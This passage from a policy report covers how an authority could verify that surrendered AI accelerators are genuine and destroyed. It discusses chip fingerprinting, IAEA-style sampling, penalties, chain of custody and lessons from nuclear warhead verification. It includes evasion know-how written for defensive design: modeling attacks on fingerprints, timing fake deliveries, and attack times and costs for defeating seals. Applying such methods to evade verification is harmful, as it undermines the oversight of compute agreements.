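There is less evidence on stability. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* mapped memory delays on an RTX 5090 once a minute for six hours at full load. Each computing block's delay typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, and every map matched the first almost perfectly. The method also distinguished this card from an RTX PRO 6000 without error. But the two cards are different products with different numbers of computing blocks, so the experiment does not show that the method can tell two RTX 5090s apart.

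Six hours is also short compared with the years between a chip's enrollment and its surrender. Tee and Happel say their chip fingerprints still need testing after transport, after restarts, at different temperatures and over a GPU's whole life. They suggest enrolling each chip under several conditions or correcting for predictable changes. Some features may not drift at all, such as the positions of the unused computing blocks on an H100. Its die has 144 blocks, but the module uses only 132, and the positions of the unused ones can differ from chip to chip.

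### Copying a fingerprint

A holder can study the real accelerator's fingerprint for as long as it likes before surrendering the chip. Random seeds, like the nonce in attestation, stop a fake from replaying recorded answers, provided there are too many seeds for the holder to try them all beforehand.

They do not prevent a modeling attack, in which the holder collects many questions and answers and trains software to predict the rest. *Existential Unforgeability in Quantum Authentication From Quantum Physical Unclonable Functions* (2024) explains that learning a PUF's behavior this way is easier than studying the physical variations behind it. At 2.9 seconds per run, a single H200 could supply almost 30,000 answers a day. Machine learning has defeated several simple PUF circuits using far fewer answers. It is unknown whether it could predict the counter race on an H200, and Tee and Happel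 leave that to future attempts to break their method.

The fake would also need to produce its prediction within the time limit. This might be easy with a small model, since the original test takes almost three seconds. Tee and Happel recommend developing many fingerprinting methods and keeping some of them secret, so that a holder could not prepare for all of them. A secret method would still need enrollment data, which the authority would have to collect without letting the holder record the program, for example by enrolling chips on its own servers.

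Fingerprinting cannot identify a chip that nobody enrolled. There appears to be no public sign that Nvidia recorded such fingerprints at the factory for the accelerators it has already sold. A new program could enroll accelerators when holders first declared them, which would take about four minutes of computing per chip with ten seeds and eight runs each. The authority could then check whether the holder later surrendered the same chip, but a decoy presented at enrollment would pass that check. The test also cannot identify a dead chip, even an enrolled one, because the chip has to run it.

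## How many units to test

A receiving authority can read every accelerator's serial number, look under every heat sink and run every unit for half an hour. Laboratory tests take hours per unit, so the authority probably has time to do them on only a sample of a large delivery. These tests are meant to find fakes that passed the quicker checks.

### The chance of missing every fake

Suppose a delivery has N units, D of them are fake, and the authority tests n units chosen at random. There are C(N, n) ways to choose n units from N, and C(N − D, n) of those choices contain no fakes. If the test always recognizes a fake, the chance of missing all of them is

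P = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

With 10 units, 2 fakes and 3 tests, this is 56/120, or 47 percent.

To find the n that keeps P down to a chosen level β, consider the fakes one at a time. The first escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the tested units are all among the other N − 1, so the second escapes with probability 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these D terms gives P exactly. Replacing each denominator with their average, N − (D − 1)/2, gives a formula that is easy to solve:

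n ≈ (1 − β^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

This version appears in a 1982 manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states have not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives a simpler formula for routine use, with N in place of the second bracket. Krieger and Burr show in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the simpler formula gives at most three more tests than necessary in cases relevant to safeguards.

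The table applies the closer formula to 10,000 accelerators, allowing a 5 percent chance of missing every fake. It assumes four hours per test and 2,000 working hours a year.

| Fakes in the delivery | Units to test | Work for one technician |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 294 | 7 months |
| 10 | About 2,590 | 5 years |
| 1 | 9,500 | 19 years |

Sampling is good at detecting large frauds but nearly useless against a single fake. The number of tests needed depends more on the share of fakes than on the size of the delivery. If 1 percent of the units are fake, the authority needs about 258 tests for a delivery of 1,000 and 298 for a delivery of 100,000.

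A less reliable test requires a larger sample. If the test catches only 80 percent of the fakes it examines, the authority has to divide the sample size by about 0.8, which raises the first figure from 294 to about 370. If only one of the 10,000 units is fake, testing all of them would still leave a 20 percent chance of missing it.

If every unit in a warehouse is a replica, testing one is enough to find a replica. Super Micro's auditors would probably have learned more by opening one server at random than by counting all 2,107. If half the servers had been real, opening five at random would have exposed at least one replica 97 percent of the time.

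Testing a sample can show that a delivery contains fakes without finding all of them. If the delivery contained 100 fakes, 294 tests would find only about three on average. The IAEA's 1982 manual counts a single defective item as detection and mentions inspecting every item as one possible response. A receiving authority could likewise test every unit after finding a fake, and withhold credit for the whole delivery until it had finished.

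### Large and small defects

Nuclear inspectors also have to find items that are only partly false. The IAEA calls this a gross defect if all or most of the declared material is missing, a partial defect if some fraction remains, and a bias defect if only a small fraction is missing. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count items to find gross defects and use instruments with an uncertainty of 1 to 10 percent to find partial defects. Bias defects require laboratory analysis, with an uncertainty of 0.1 to 1 percent.

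The IAEA starts with the amount it wants to detect, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. It divides this by the amount in each item to get D, the smallest number of items a state would have to tamper with to take that much. If each item holds 2 kilograms, D is four. A state that takes only part of the material in each item has to tamper with more of them. The IAEA then sets a target chance of detection, commonly 20, 50 or 90 percent.

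Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, work through an example with 2,500 fuel assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins and 2 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors have three instruments:

- A simple viewer takes about 3 seconds per assembly but notices a problem only if every pin is gone.
- A digital viewer takes one or two minutes and notices if at least 30 percent of the pins are gone.
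- A gamma-ray scanner takes about seven minutes and can detect a single missing pin.

For a 90 percent chance of detection, the inspectors need to check 172 assemblies with the first instrument, 543 with the second and 379 with the third. This would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Most of the difficulty comes from a state that removes 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, just too few for the digital viewer to notice. Quick checks cannot make up for a lack of slow ones in this case. In another example, inspectors who scan 20 of 2,000 assemblies and check the rest with the simple viewer have only about a 3 percent chance of detection. Similarly, a holder who knows what an authority's quick tests measure could design fakes that just pass them.

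The next table applies this approach to a holder who wants to withhold the computing power of 100 H100s from a delivery of 10,000. The values for the partial and bias defects are invented for illustration.

| Defect | Example in an accelerator | Fakes the holder needs | Tests for a 95 percent chance of detection | What the test has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | The die is missing | 100 | 294 | The unit cannot compute |
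| Partial | A unit stripped of parts that made up half its value | 200 | 148 | Memory or speed is far below normal |
| Bias | A slightly lesser model, worth 5 percent less | 2,000 | 14 | Speed is a few percent below normal |

Smaller defects need fewer tests because the holder has to make more fakes, but the tests have to be more precise. For bias defects, it can help to analyze the tested items together. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* explains that a statistic calculated across all of them detects small falsifications better than judging each item separately.

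Suppose genuine H100s take 86 milliseconds on average to multiply two matrices, and individual units typically vary by 2 milliseconds. A single unit that takes 88 milliseconds looks normal. But the average of 100 genuine units should vary by only 0.2 milliseconds, so an average of 88 would be far outside the expected range. The comparison works only if the authority has an accurate average for genuine units and tests all the units under the same conditions.

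The formula also assumes that all items are worth the same. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where items differ in value and a state takes what it wants from as few of them as possible. In a mixed delivery of A100s and H100s, a holder would fake the H100s first. The authority should therefore sort the units by model and draw a separate sample from each group.

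### When genuine units fail

When fakes are rare, many of the units that fail a test will be genuine, even if the test wrongly fails far fewer genuine units than the laboratories described earlier. The IAEA generally sets a low false alarm probability, such as 1 percent. Suppose a test for accelerators has that same false alarm rate and catches 80 percent of fakes, and the authority uses it on 10,000 units, 100 of which are fake. The test would catch 80 of the fakes and wrongly fail 99 of the 9,900 genuine units, so only 80 of the 179 failed units, or about 45 percent, would be fake.

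In general, if a share q of the units is fake, and the test fails a share s of the fakes and a share f of the genuine units, the share of failures that are fake is

qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

If only one unit in 1,000 were fake, this would fall to about 7 percent. If the holder were entirely honest, every failure would be a false alarm.

A second test on the 179 failures would clear nearly all the genuine units among them. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, 64 fakes and about one genuine unit would fail again, so more than 98 percent of the double failures would be fake. But 36 fakes would escape instead of 20. The authority could instead give both tests to every unit and reject any that failed either one. This would catch 96 fakes but also reject 197 genuine units.

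Requiring a unit to fail two tests helps less if the same features can cause errors in both, as might happen with tests at two laboratories. If half the genuine units that failed the first test also failed the second, only about 56 percent of the units that failed both would be fake. The second test should therefore be of a different kind from the first.

False alarms matter even more when a single failure counts as detection. In a sample of 294 units from an honest holder, a test that wrongly fails 1 percent of genuine units has a 95 percent chance of failing at least one, so an authority that treated one failure as proof of fraud would accuse almost every honest holder. Counting the failures would not help much, since an honest holder would average about three and a holder with 100 fakes about five.

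Requiring a chip to fail two independent tests reduces the risk of falsely accusing an honest holder from 95 percent to about 3 percent. But only 64 percent of the fakes in the sample would fail both tests, so the authority would need to sample about 460 units to have a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one of 100 fakes.

### Drawing the sample

All these figures assume that the holder cannot influence or predict which units the authority tests. The supplier who had 18 genuine memory chips tested and then shipped 10,000 others shows what can happen otherwise. The authority should therefore choose the sample after delivery, when the holder can no longer reach the units.

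Avellar and Grunewald propose return requests that give owners advance notice. This matters less for checking that a chip is still in an authorized country than it would in a surrender program, where a holder with the same notice could send real chips for the selected numbers and fakes for the rest.

A holder may also suspect the authority of choosing units unfairly, especially if the two are from rival countries. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a solution for digital data, such as secret AI test questions. The data's owner first registers a coded list of every item with several independent servers. A public network then picks the sample by producing a random number that neither the owner nor the auditors control. Anyone can repeat the calculation later.

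For accelerators, the two sides could agree on a list of the delivered units and publish a digest of it. They would then use the next random number from the network to pick the units to test. As with the digital version, this method cannot reveal anything the holder left off the list.

Letting the holder choose among repeated draws would make detection less likely. In an example from Karamuk and colleagues, 10 of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are sampled. The owner escapes detection 35 percent of the time with one draw, but 88 percent of the time with five secret draws to choose from. A holder could try something similar by withdrawing a delivery after an unfavorable draw and blaming a paperwork error. The authority should forbid withdrawals after the draw and count any selected unit that goes missing as a failure.

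The sample should also include units from every part of the delivery. Suppose 10,000 accelerators arrive on 100 pallets of 100, and one pallet contains only fakes. If the authority picks three pallets at random and tests everything on them, it runs 300 tests but has only a 3 percent chance of finding a fake. If it tests three random units from every pallet, it is certain to find one. If the holder instead puts one fake on each pallet, the second method still has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

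Testing at the holder's own site requires further precautions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors choose chips at random by their identifiers and visit at random times and on short notice. The IAEA sometimes inspects several facilities at once to keep a state from moving the same material between them and having it counted twice. Companies could move genuine H100s between data centers in the same way.

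### The penalty needed to deter

A small sample may still deter cheating if the penalty is large enough. If the fake costs almost nothing, the earlier comparison of an honest holder with a cheat implies that the penalty must be at least (1 − p)/p times the gain, where p is the chance of detection. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the penalty must be 9 times the gain if the chance of detection is 10 percent, and 19 times if it is 5 percent. For an H100 worth $31,000, those penalties are $279,000 and $589,000.

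The smallest frauds need the largest penalties relative to the gain. With 294 tests on 10,000 units, a single fake has a 2.9 percent chance of detection, so the penalty has to be about 33 times the gain, or $1 million. A holder with 100 fakes would gain $3.1 million but has a 95 percent chance of being caught. If the authority then finds all the fakes and recovers the real accelerators, a further penalty of about $163,000 would make the scheme unprofitable. If it cannot recover them, the penalty has to be about $3.3 million.

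Even without a fine, testing a sample limits how many accelerators a holder can expect to keep. If one detected fake leads the authority to recover every real chip, the holder keeps D accelerators with probability P and none otherwise. With 294 tests, the holder keeps the most on average by submitting about 34 fakes, and that average is only about 12 accelerators.

A state that no fine would deter might still refuse a 50 percent chance of success if discovery would end the agreement.

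The authority should also avoid running out of tests before deliveries end. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes an inspector with a limited number of inspections over a period. If the inspector can commit to a random plan, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. A holder who knew that the laboratory had used its last test in May could deliver its fakes in June. Keeping some tests for the last deliveries would prevent this.

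### One chip or a cluster

A single hidden H100 can run many AI models or be sold, but it is of little use for training a large model. The table shows how hard it would be to withhold different numbers of H100s from a delivery of 10,000, and how long those chips would take to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The training times are estimates for chips that run at 40 percent of their peak speed and lose no further time communicating with each other.

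| H100s kept | Tests for a 95 percent chance of detection | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 800 years |
| 16 | 1,707 | 50 years |
| 128 | 230 | 6 years |
| 2,048 | 14 | 5 months |

Sampling is therefore most likely to miss the frauds that are least useful for training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit's proposal for inspecting chips in use, relies on a similar relationship. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in a forbidden training run equals the share of the owner's chips that the run needed, so detecting a larger run takes fewer inspections.

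A state could try to get around this by having many companies each keep a few chips. Suppose 128 companies each deliver 10,000 accelerators and keep 16, or 2,048 in total. If the authority tests 15 units from each company, it has only a 2.4 percent chance of catching a given company. But the chance that all 128 escape detection is 0.976^128, or just under 5 percent.

The IAEA's 1982 manual proves more generally that if inspectors size the sample for each group as though the whole diversion had taken place there, the overall chance of detection stays the same however the state divides the diversion among the groups. In practice this is only approximately true. In an example from Krieger and colleagues with two groups of fuel assemblies, sampling plans designed separately for each group to give 90 percent detection gave only 88 percent when the state took material from both. A receiving authority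 would also need to combine results across companies and treat a fake from one as a reason to examine the others.

Finding a hidden cluster after surrender would take much more work. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates how many sites inspectors would have to visit each year for a 95 percent chance of finding part of a secret training run within two years. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, they would need 329 visits a year if the chips were in groups of 2,048, but 24,112 if they were in groups of 16. These figures assume that inspectors know the size of the groups and always find the chips when they visit the right site. If inspectors found the chips on only half of those visits, the number for groups of 16 would double to 48,224 a year, well above the roughly 30,000 annual inspections by the US workplace safety agency.

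## Keeping the tested chip and the destroyed chip the same

Testing achieves nothing if somebody swaps a tested accelerator for a fake on the way to the shredder. The holder may want the real chip back, or a guard may want to sell it. At $31,000 each, ten H100s are worth more than most guards earn in several years. The receiving authority therefore needs a chain of custody, an unbroken record of where each unit has been and who could have touched it.

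### From delivery to destruction

The table follows a unit through the program and lists the points where a swap is possible.

| Point | Possible swap | Main controls | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first reading | A driver or dock worker takes a real unit and leaves a fake | Both sides open the boxes together, read every identifier and take photographs | A dead unit cannot report its on-die identifier, and photographs do not show what is under a heat sink |
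| Between tests | A technician sends a different unit on to the next bench | A tag on every unit and a new reading at each bench | Staff get careless when a check almost never finds anything |
| In storage | Someone opens a cage at night | Seals, cameras, and two locks whose keys belong to different organizations | Seals are easy to defeat, and somebody has to watch the recordings |
| In transport | A crew swaps crates, or the whole truck | Sealed crates, escorts and a full reading on arrival | Vehicles are hard to seal, and the reading finds a swap only after the real unit has gone |
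| At the shredder | A scrap board goes in and the real unit leaves in a bag | A last reading beside the machine, with both sides watching | Nobody can identify the unit once the machine has shredded it |

The first reading matters most because it establishes who is responsible for a fake. If staff open a crate a week after delivery and find one, they and the holder can blame each other. Reading every unit at the handover, with both sides present, avoids this dispute. The two sides also have to agree beforehand who bears the risk during transport.

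After that, a working accelerator is easier to track than most valuable goods because staff can check its secret key as often as they like. The most useful time to do this is just before destruction. If it took half an hour to load, start and read a server with eight modules, one server could process 10,000 modules in about 16 working weeks, and four servers would need about four.

The remaining chance to swap a chip comes between the server and the shredder. The authority could reduce that risk by putting a saw a few steps from the server and cutting through the die and memory stacks as soon as each module comes out. The shredder could then be in another building. If working modules instead waited months for a shredder, their security would depend on seals, locks and guards the whole time.

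Some units will have to wait anyway, such as those in line for laboratory tests. Units that no longer work also need physical protection, because they cannot sign a reply to show that they are the ones inspectors examined.

### How quickly people can defeat seals

A seal leaves evidence that someone got in but, unlike a lock, does not keep people out. An intruder defeats a seal by opening it and then closing or replacing it so that inspectors notice nothing during their usual check.

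Most of the public evidence on seals comes from Roger Johnston's group, which worked at Los Alamos and later Argonne, both US national laboratories. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia (1996) report that they defeated all 94 kinds of seal they tried. Their 132 successful attacks took between 3 seconds and 125 minutes, and averaged 4.3 minutes and $56 each.

By 2006 the group had studied 244 kinds of seal in detail. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the fastest attack on each kind took a median of 43 seconds, and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Seal prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) reports that 19 percent of these seals had a role in nuclear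 safeguards.

These figures are for one well-practiced person using simple tools, and they exclude practice time. They also depend partly on the group's judgment. It tried only about 14 percent of its 393 attacks on people who used or inspected the seals. For another 34 percent, it had no users to ask and relied on its own experience. Some attacks might therefore fail against an alert inspector.

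Inspectors may not be very alert, though. At a 2006 symposium, a student on Johnston's team tampered with product packages, and 71 experts in tamper detection did no better than chance at spotting it. The result may not apply equally to cargo seals, but it is a reason not to rely on a quick look.

Suppose a single seal protects a cage of 100 H100s worth $3.1 million. A thief might open the seal in a minute, but would also have to bring in 100 fakes and carry out 100 modules, which guards and cameras can make much harder. The authority should also reread a random sample of modules from each cage, even if the seal looks intact.

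Johnston says that 60 percent of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seals. But *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never adopted such changes.

Johnston's group also designed seals that store secret information when staff install them and erase it when someone opens them. To hide the tampering, an intruder would have to restore information they never had. An ordinary seal has to keep the evidence of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives the intruder time to hide it. Johnston and Warner admit that battery life, reliability and false alarms are unresolved problems.

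### Tags that resist copying

A dishonest person can copy a tag or move it to another object. *SPOQchain* (2024), a proposal for tracing goods, would replace barcodes with random features that even the manufacturer cannot reproduce, such as the arrangement of fibers in paper. The chip fingerprints described earlier use the same idea, but these features are on a label, so checking them does not require running the accelerator.

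*Unclonable anti-counterfeiting labels based on microlens arrays and luminescent microparticles* (2021) describes one version, in which the manufacturer attaches a label with randomly placed glowing particles, measures the pattern and stores it in a database. Anyone with a suitable reader can later compare the label with the record. The reader is simple, which would help an authority with many test benches.

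Nuclear inspectors have used the same principle. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) mentions seals that contain randomly scattered reflective particles, so nobody can break a seal and replace it with a matching one.

A label that nobody can copy does not prove what is underneath it. On an accelerator, the authority should put the label across the edge where the package meets the board, so that anyone who lifts off the package has to break the label. The adhesive would have to survive the heat of a long test at full load. The label protects the unit only from the moment staff attach it, so it would not expose a chip that was already fake when it arrived.

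### Telling a real warhead from a hoax

Arms control researchers have worked on substitution since the 1960s. A state that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead could take apart a mock object and hide the real one, as *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains. Inspectors cannot look inside to check, because the state wants to keep the design secret.

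In 1967, the US government tested how much access inspectors would need to tell real nuclear weapons from fakes. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) reports that teams examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. Teams that could inspect only the outside recognized 3 percent of the fakes, while teams that could also use radiation detectors and X-ray images recognized 62 percent. These scores were low partly because inspectors had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason to call it fake. In a later exercise on paper, specialists received the information that full access would provide and identified every weapon correctly.

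Since then, researchers have looked for ways to recognize a warhead without seeing its design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes two approaches. In the attribute approach, inspectors measure a few agreed features, such as the mass of plutonium. A device called an information barrier processes the measurements and shows only a green or red light. However, a fake warhead with the right features would also get a green light.

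The template approach compares each object with a warhead that inspectors trust. It can catch a hoax that has the right amount of plutonium in the wrong arrangement. But if the trusted warhead is a hoax, every matching hoax will pass. Inspectors might reduce this risk by taking the template from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, since a state has good reason to keep real warheads on those missiles.

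Inspectors can even compare two objects without anyone recording the design. *ZKPs* (2020) outlines a method in which the host secretly prepares two films, each carrying the negative of the image that a real warhead should produce. The inspectors put one film behind the template and the other behind the object being checked, then expose both to radiation. If the objects match, each positive image cancels its negative and both films turn a uniform gray.

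The inspectors choose which film goes where. A host presenting a hoax could prepare one film to match the hoax, but half the time the inspectors would put that film behind the real warhead, and the mismatch would show. A hoax therefore has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, and about 1 in 1,000 of passing ten. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment in which key parts of this method worked with neutrons and non-electronic detectors.

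### What went wrong in Norway

Britain and Norway tested a complete chain of custody in June 2009. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2010), a joint paper by the two governments, describes the exercise. The countries swapped roles so that no British secrets were at risk. Norwegians played a nuclear state, and British inspectors followed a mock weapon containing radioactive cobalt through several days of dismantlement.

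The Norwegian hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors added a random pattern of glitter in adhesive to stop the hosts from swapping one seal for another. They photographed each seal, took a second picture later, and flicked between the two on a screen to look for changes. This worked well, but some seals began to peel off the painted walls. Others were in places where it was hard to take a clear picture, and the large number of seals took a long time to install and check. The inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal.

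The hosts did not have enough staff to both escort the inspectors and help with the technical work, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts also supplied all the equipment used inside the dismantlement area, and the inspectors did not check during the exercise whether anyone had altered it.

More seriously, the inspectors could not tell whether the object they started with was the declared bomb. The information barrier showed only that it contained the expected radioactive material. The governments call this the initialization problem. Even a perfect chain of custody would have shown only that the object that came out was the one that went in, and that object could have been a hoax.

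Both teams nevertheless reported high confidence in the result. That is weak evidence that the controls would stop a determined cheat, because nobody in the exercise was trying to cheat.

### Chips are easier to identify but harder to guard

The initialization problem is much smaller for accelerators than for nuclear weapons, because inspectors can open accelerators, run them and compare them one by one with a production record. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967) concluded that the only way to be sure a weapon was real was to fire it, which the agency considered neither acceptable nor sensible.

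There is also less to hide, because China can already study Nvidia's chips in its own laboratories. Only designs that a company has never sold might justify something like an information barrier.

Accelerators are harder to guard than warheads. The exercise in Norway needed a week and two teams for one bomb, while a receiving authority might have 10,000 units in a single delivery. Warheads, unlike chips, also contain radioactive material that detectors at a doorway can often pick up. In a larger exercise in 2011, American and British teams surrounded the dismantlement area with a "Room-within-a-Room" that combined cameras, tamper-indicating panels, seals and radiation detectors (US National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017).

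An authority could copy most of this arrangement and put the test benches and saw inside a single enclosure with one exit. It would need metal detectors and X-ray machines instead of radiation detectors, because accelerators are not radioactive. A bare H100 package fits in a coat pocket, so guards would have to search everyone who left. They would also have to check people on the way in, since a thief would need to bring a fake to replace the real chip.

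Alarms in such a room would be frequent and would usually have harmless causes. During the exercise in Norway, an employee who didn't know about it pulled on a sealed door, and the inspectors had to use simulated camera footage to work out what had happened. A receiving authority should therefore cover each point with two different controls, so that staff can use one to investigate a failure of the other.

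### Inspectors who can be bribed or fooled

These controls work only if people apply them, as the auditor's absence in the Super Micro case showed. If there is only one inspector, a holder who kept 100 H100s could also pay that inspector a large bribe and still profit.

Working in pairs helps most if nobody knows the pairs in advance. Suppose 2 of the authority's 20 inspectors take bribes. A lone inspector drawn by lot each morning would be corrupt one day in 10 on average, while both members of a pair drawn the same way would be corrupt one day in 190. The holder would also have to bribe inspectors without knowing whether they would work together.

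The two inspectors in each pair should have different interests. The holder's representative can protect it against false accusations but has little reason to expose its fakes. In an agreement between the US and China, each side would have a strong reason to examine the other's accelerators carefully. In a domestic program, the second inspector could come from a separate agency or an outside auditor.

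Rotation also limits friendships. The British and Norwegian teams became friendlier as the week went on, which built trust but made it harder to keep a professional distance. But frequent changes require careful handovers between shifts, a need American and British organizers stressed after a 2008 exercise. A new team that does not know about a damaged seal or a missing unit might treat it as normal.

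Honest inspectors can still get wrong results if someone has tampered with their equipment. In the 1967 test, inspectors analyzed uranium and plutonium in laboratories that the hosts controlled, and the hosts secretly interfered with 187 of the 504 operations. The inspectors caught only seven of these, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or laboratory staff made mistakes. A final team of three professional scientists caught none.

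Inspectors could bring their own equipment, but the host may fear that it contains hidden recorders. The National Nuclear Security Administration describes this as a conflict between the host's need to certify the equipment and the inspectors' need to authenticate it. For warheads, one answer is to keep the equipment simple. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built from a few discrete analog parts so that both sides would have less to check.

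The server used to test an H100 can't be a simple machine, because it needs a modern processor and a great deal of software. But the test can be repeated as often as the two sides like, so each could bring its own server and test every accelerator on both. If the holder had rigged its server to pass fakes, or the authority had rigged its server to fail genuine units, the two servers' results would differ. Inspectors would then investigate the servers before accusing anyone.

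The authority should also test its own staff. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, recommend having people think like an adversary to find weaknesses. A small team could slip known fakes into deliveries or try to carry a marked accelerator out of the building. If inspectors found only 12 of 20 planted fakes, the authority would learn that its detection rate was closer to 60 percent than to the rate it had planned for.

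### What the remains can prove

If someone later suspects a swap, the chip's remains may be the only physical evidence. How much those remains can prove depends on the size of the pieces.

Weight is the easiest property to measure, but it is one of the least useful. In the 1967 test, the inspectors' weights before and after dismantlement differed by as much as 800 pounds for one batch. This was about 3 percent of the batch's weight but equaled about 93 percent of all the nuclear material recovered from a batch. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributed the errors to unreliable scales, different record systems and inspectors' mistakes.

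With such an error, missing dies would be even harder to detect in a load of accelerators. At a typical silicon thickness of about 0.78 millimeters, an H100 die weighs about 1.5 grams. If a module without its heat sink weighed a kilogram, a figure chosen for illustration, 10,000 modules would weigh 10 tonnes and their dies about 15 kilograms, or 0.15 percent of the total. Every die could be missing without a noticeable difference in weight. A forger could also add metal to a replica until it had the right weight.

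Counting dies is better. After cutting the modules, staff could lay the halves in numbered trays, photograph them and have both sides count them. The count would expose empty boards, and a microscope could distinguish an H100 from a plastic die or an older model. Neither check would show which H100 was in the tray, so a holder could still have substituted a dead unit for a working one before the cut.

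To link a piece to its unit, the authority could engrave its own number on the back of each die at the first reading. When staff cut the die, they would keep the piece with the number and photograph the broken edge. Breaks in silicon are irregular, so the edge would be another hard-to-copy tag. If the kept piece included the fuses that store the secret key, someone might try to read them, so the authority should ask the manufacturer to revoke the unit's certificate after destruction.

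Finer shredding removes more of this evidence. A shredder that produced pieces 2 millimeters across would turn each H100 die into about 200 fragments, and 10,000 dies into about 2 million. Nobody could count the dies or match a fragment to a serial number, but a fragment that size still contains circuits, so a laboratory could tell which model it came from. If a tenth of the silicon came from older chips and the shreds were well mixed, a random sample of 30 fragments would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one from an older chip. Grinding the chips to powder would prevent a laboratory from identifying the model as well.

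Manufacturers would probably prefer that chips be ground to powder, because this protects their designs and stops anyone from salvaging parts. But sawing is enough to put an accelerator out of use, so the authority could cut each unit immediately after the final reading, keep the numbered pieces until the deadline for appeals, and then grind them up.
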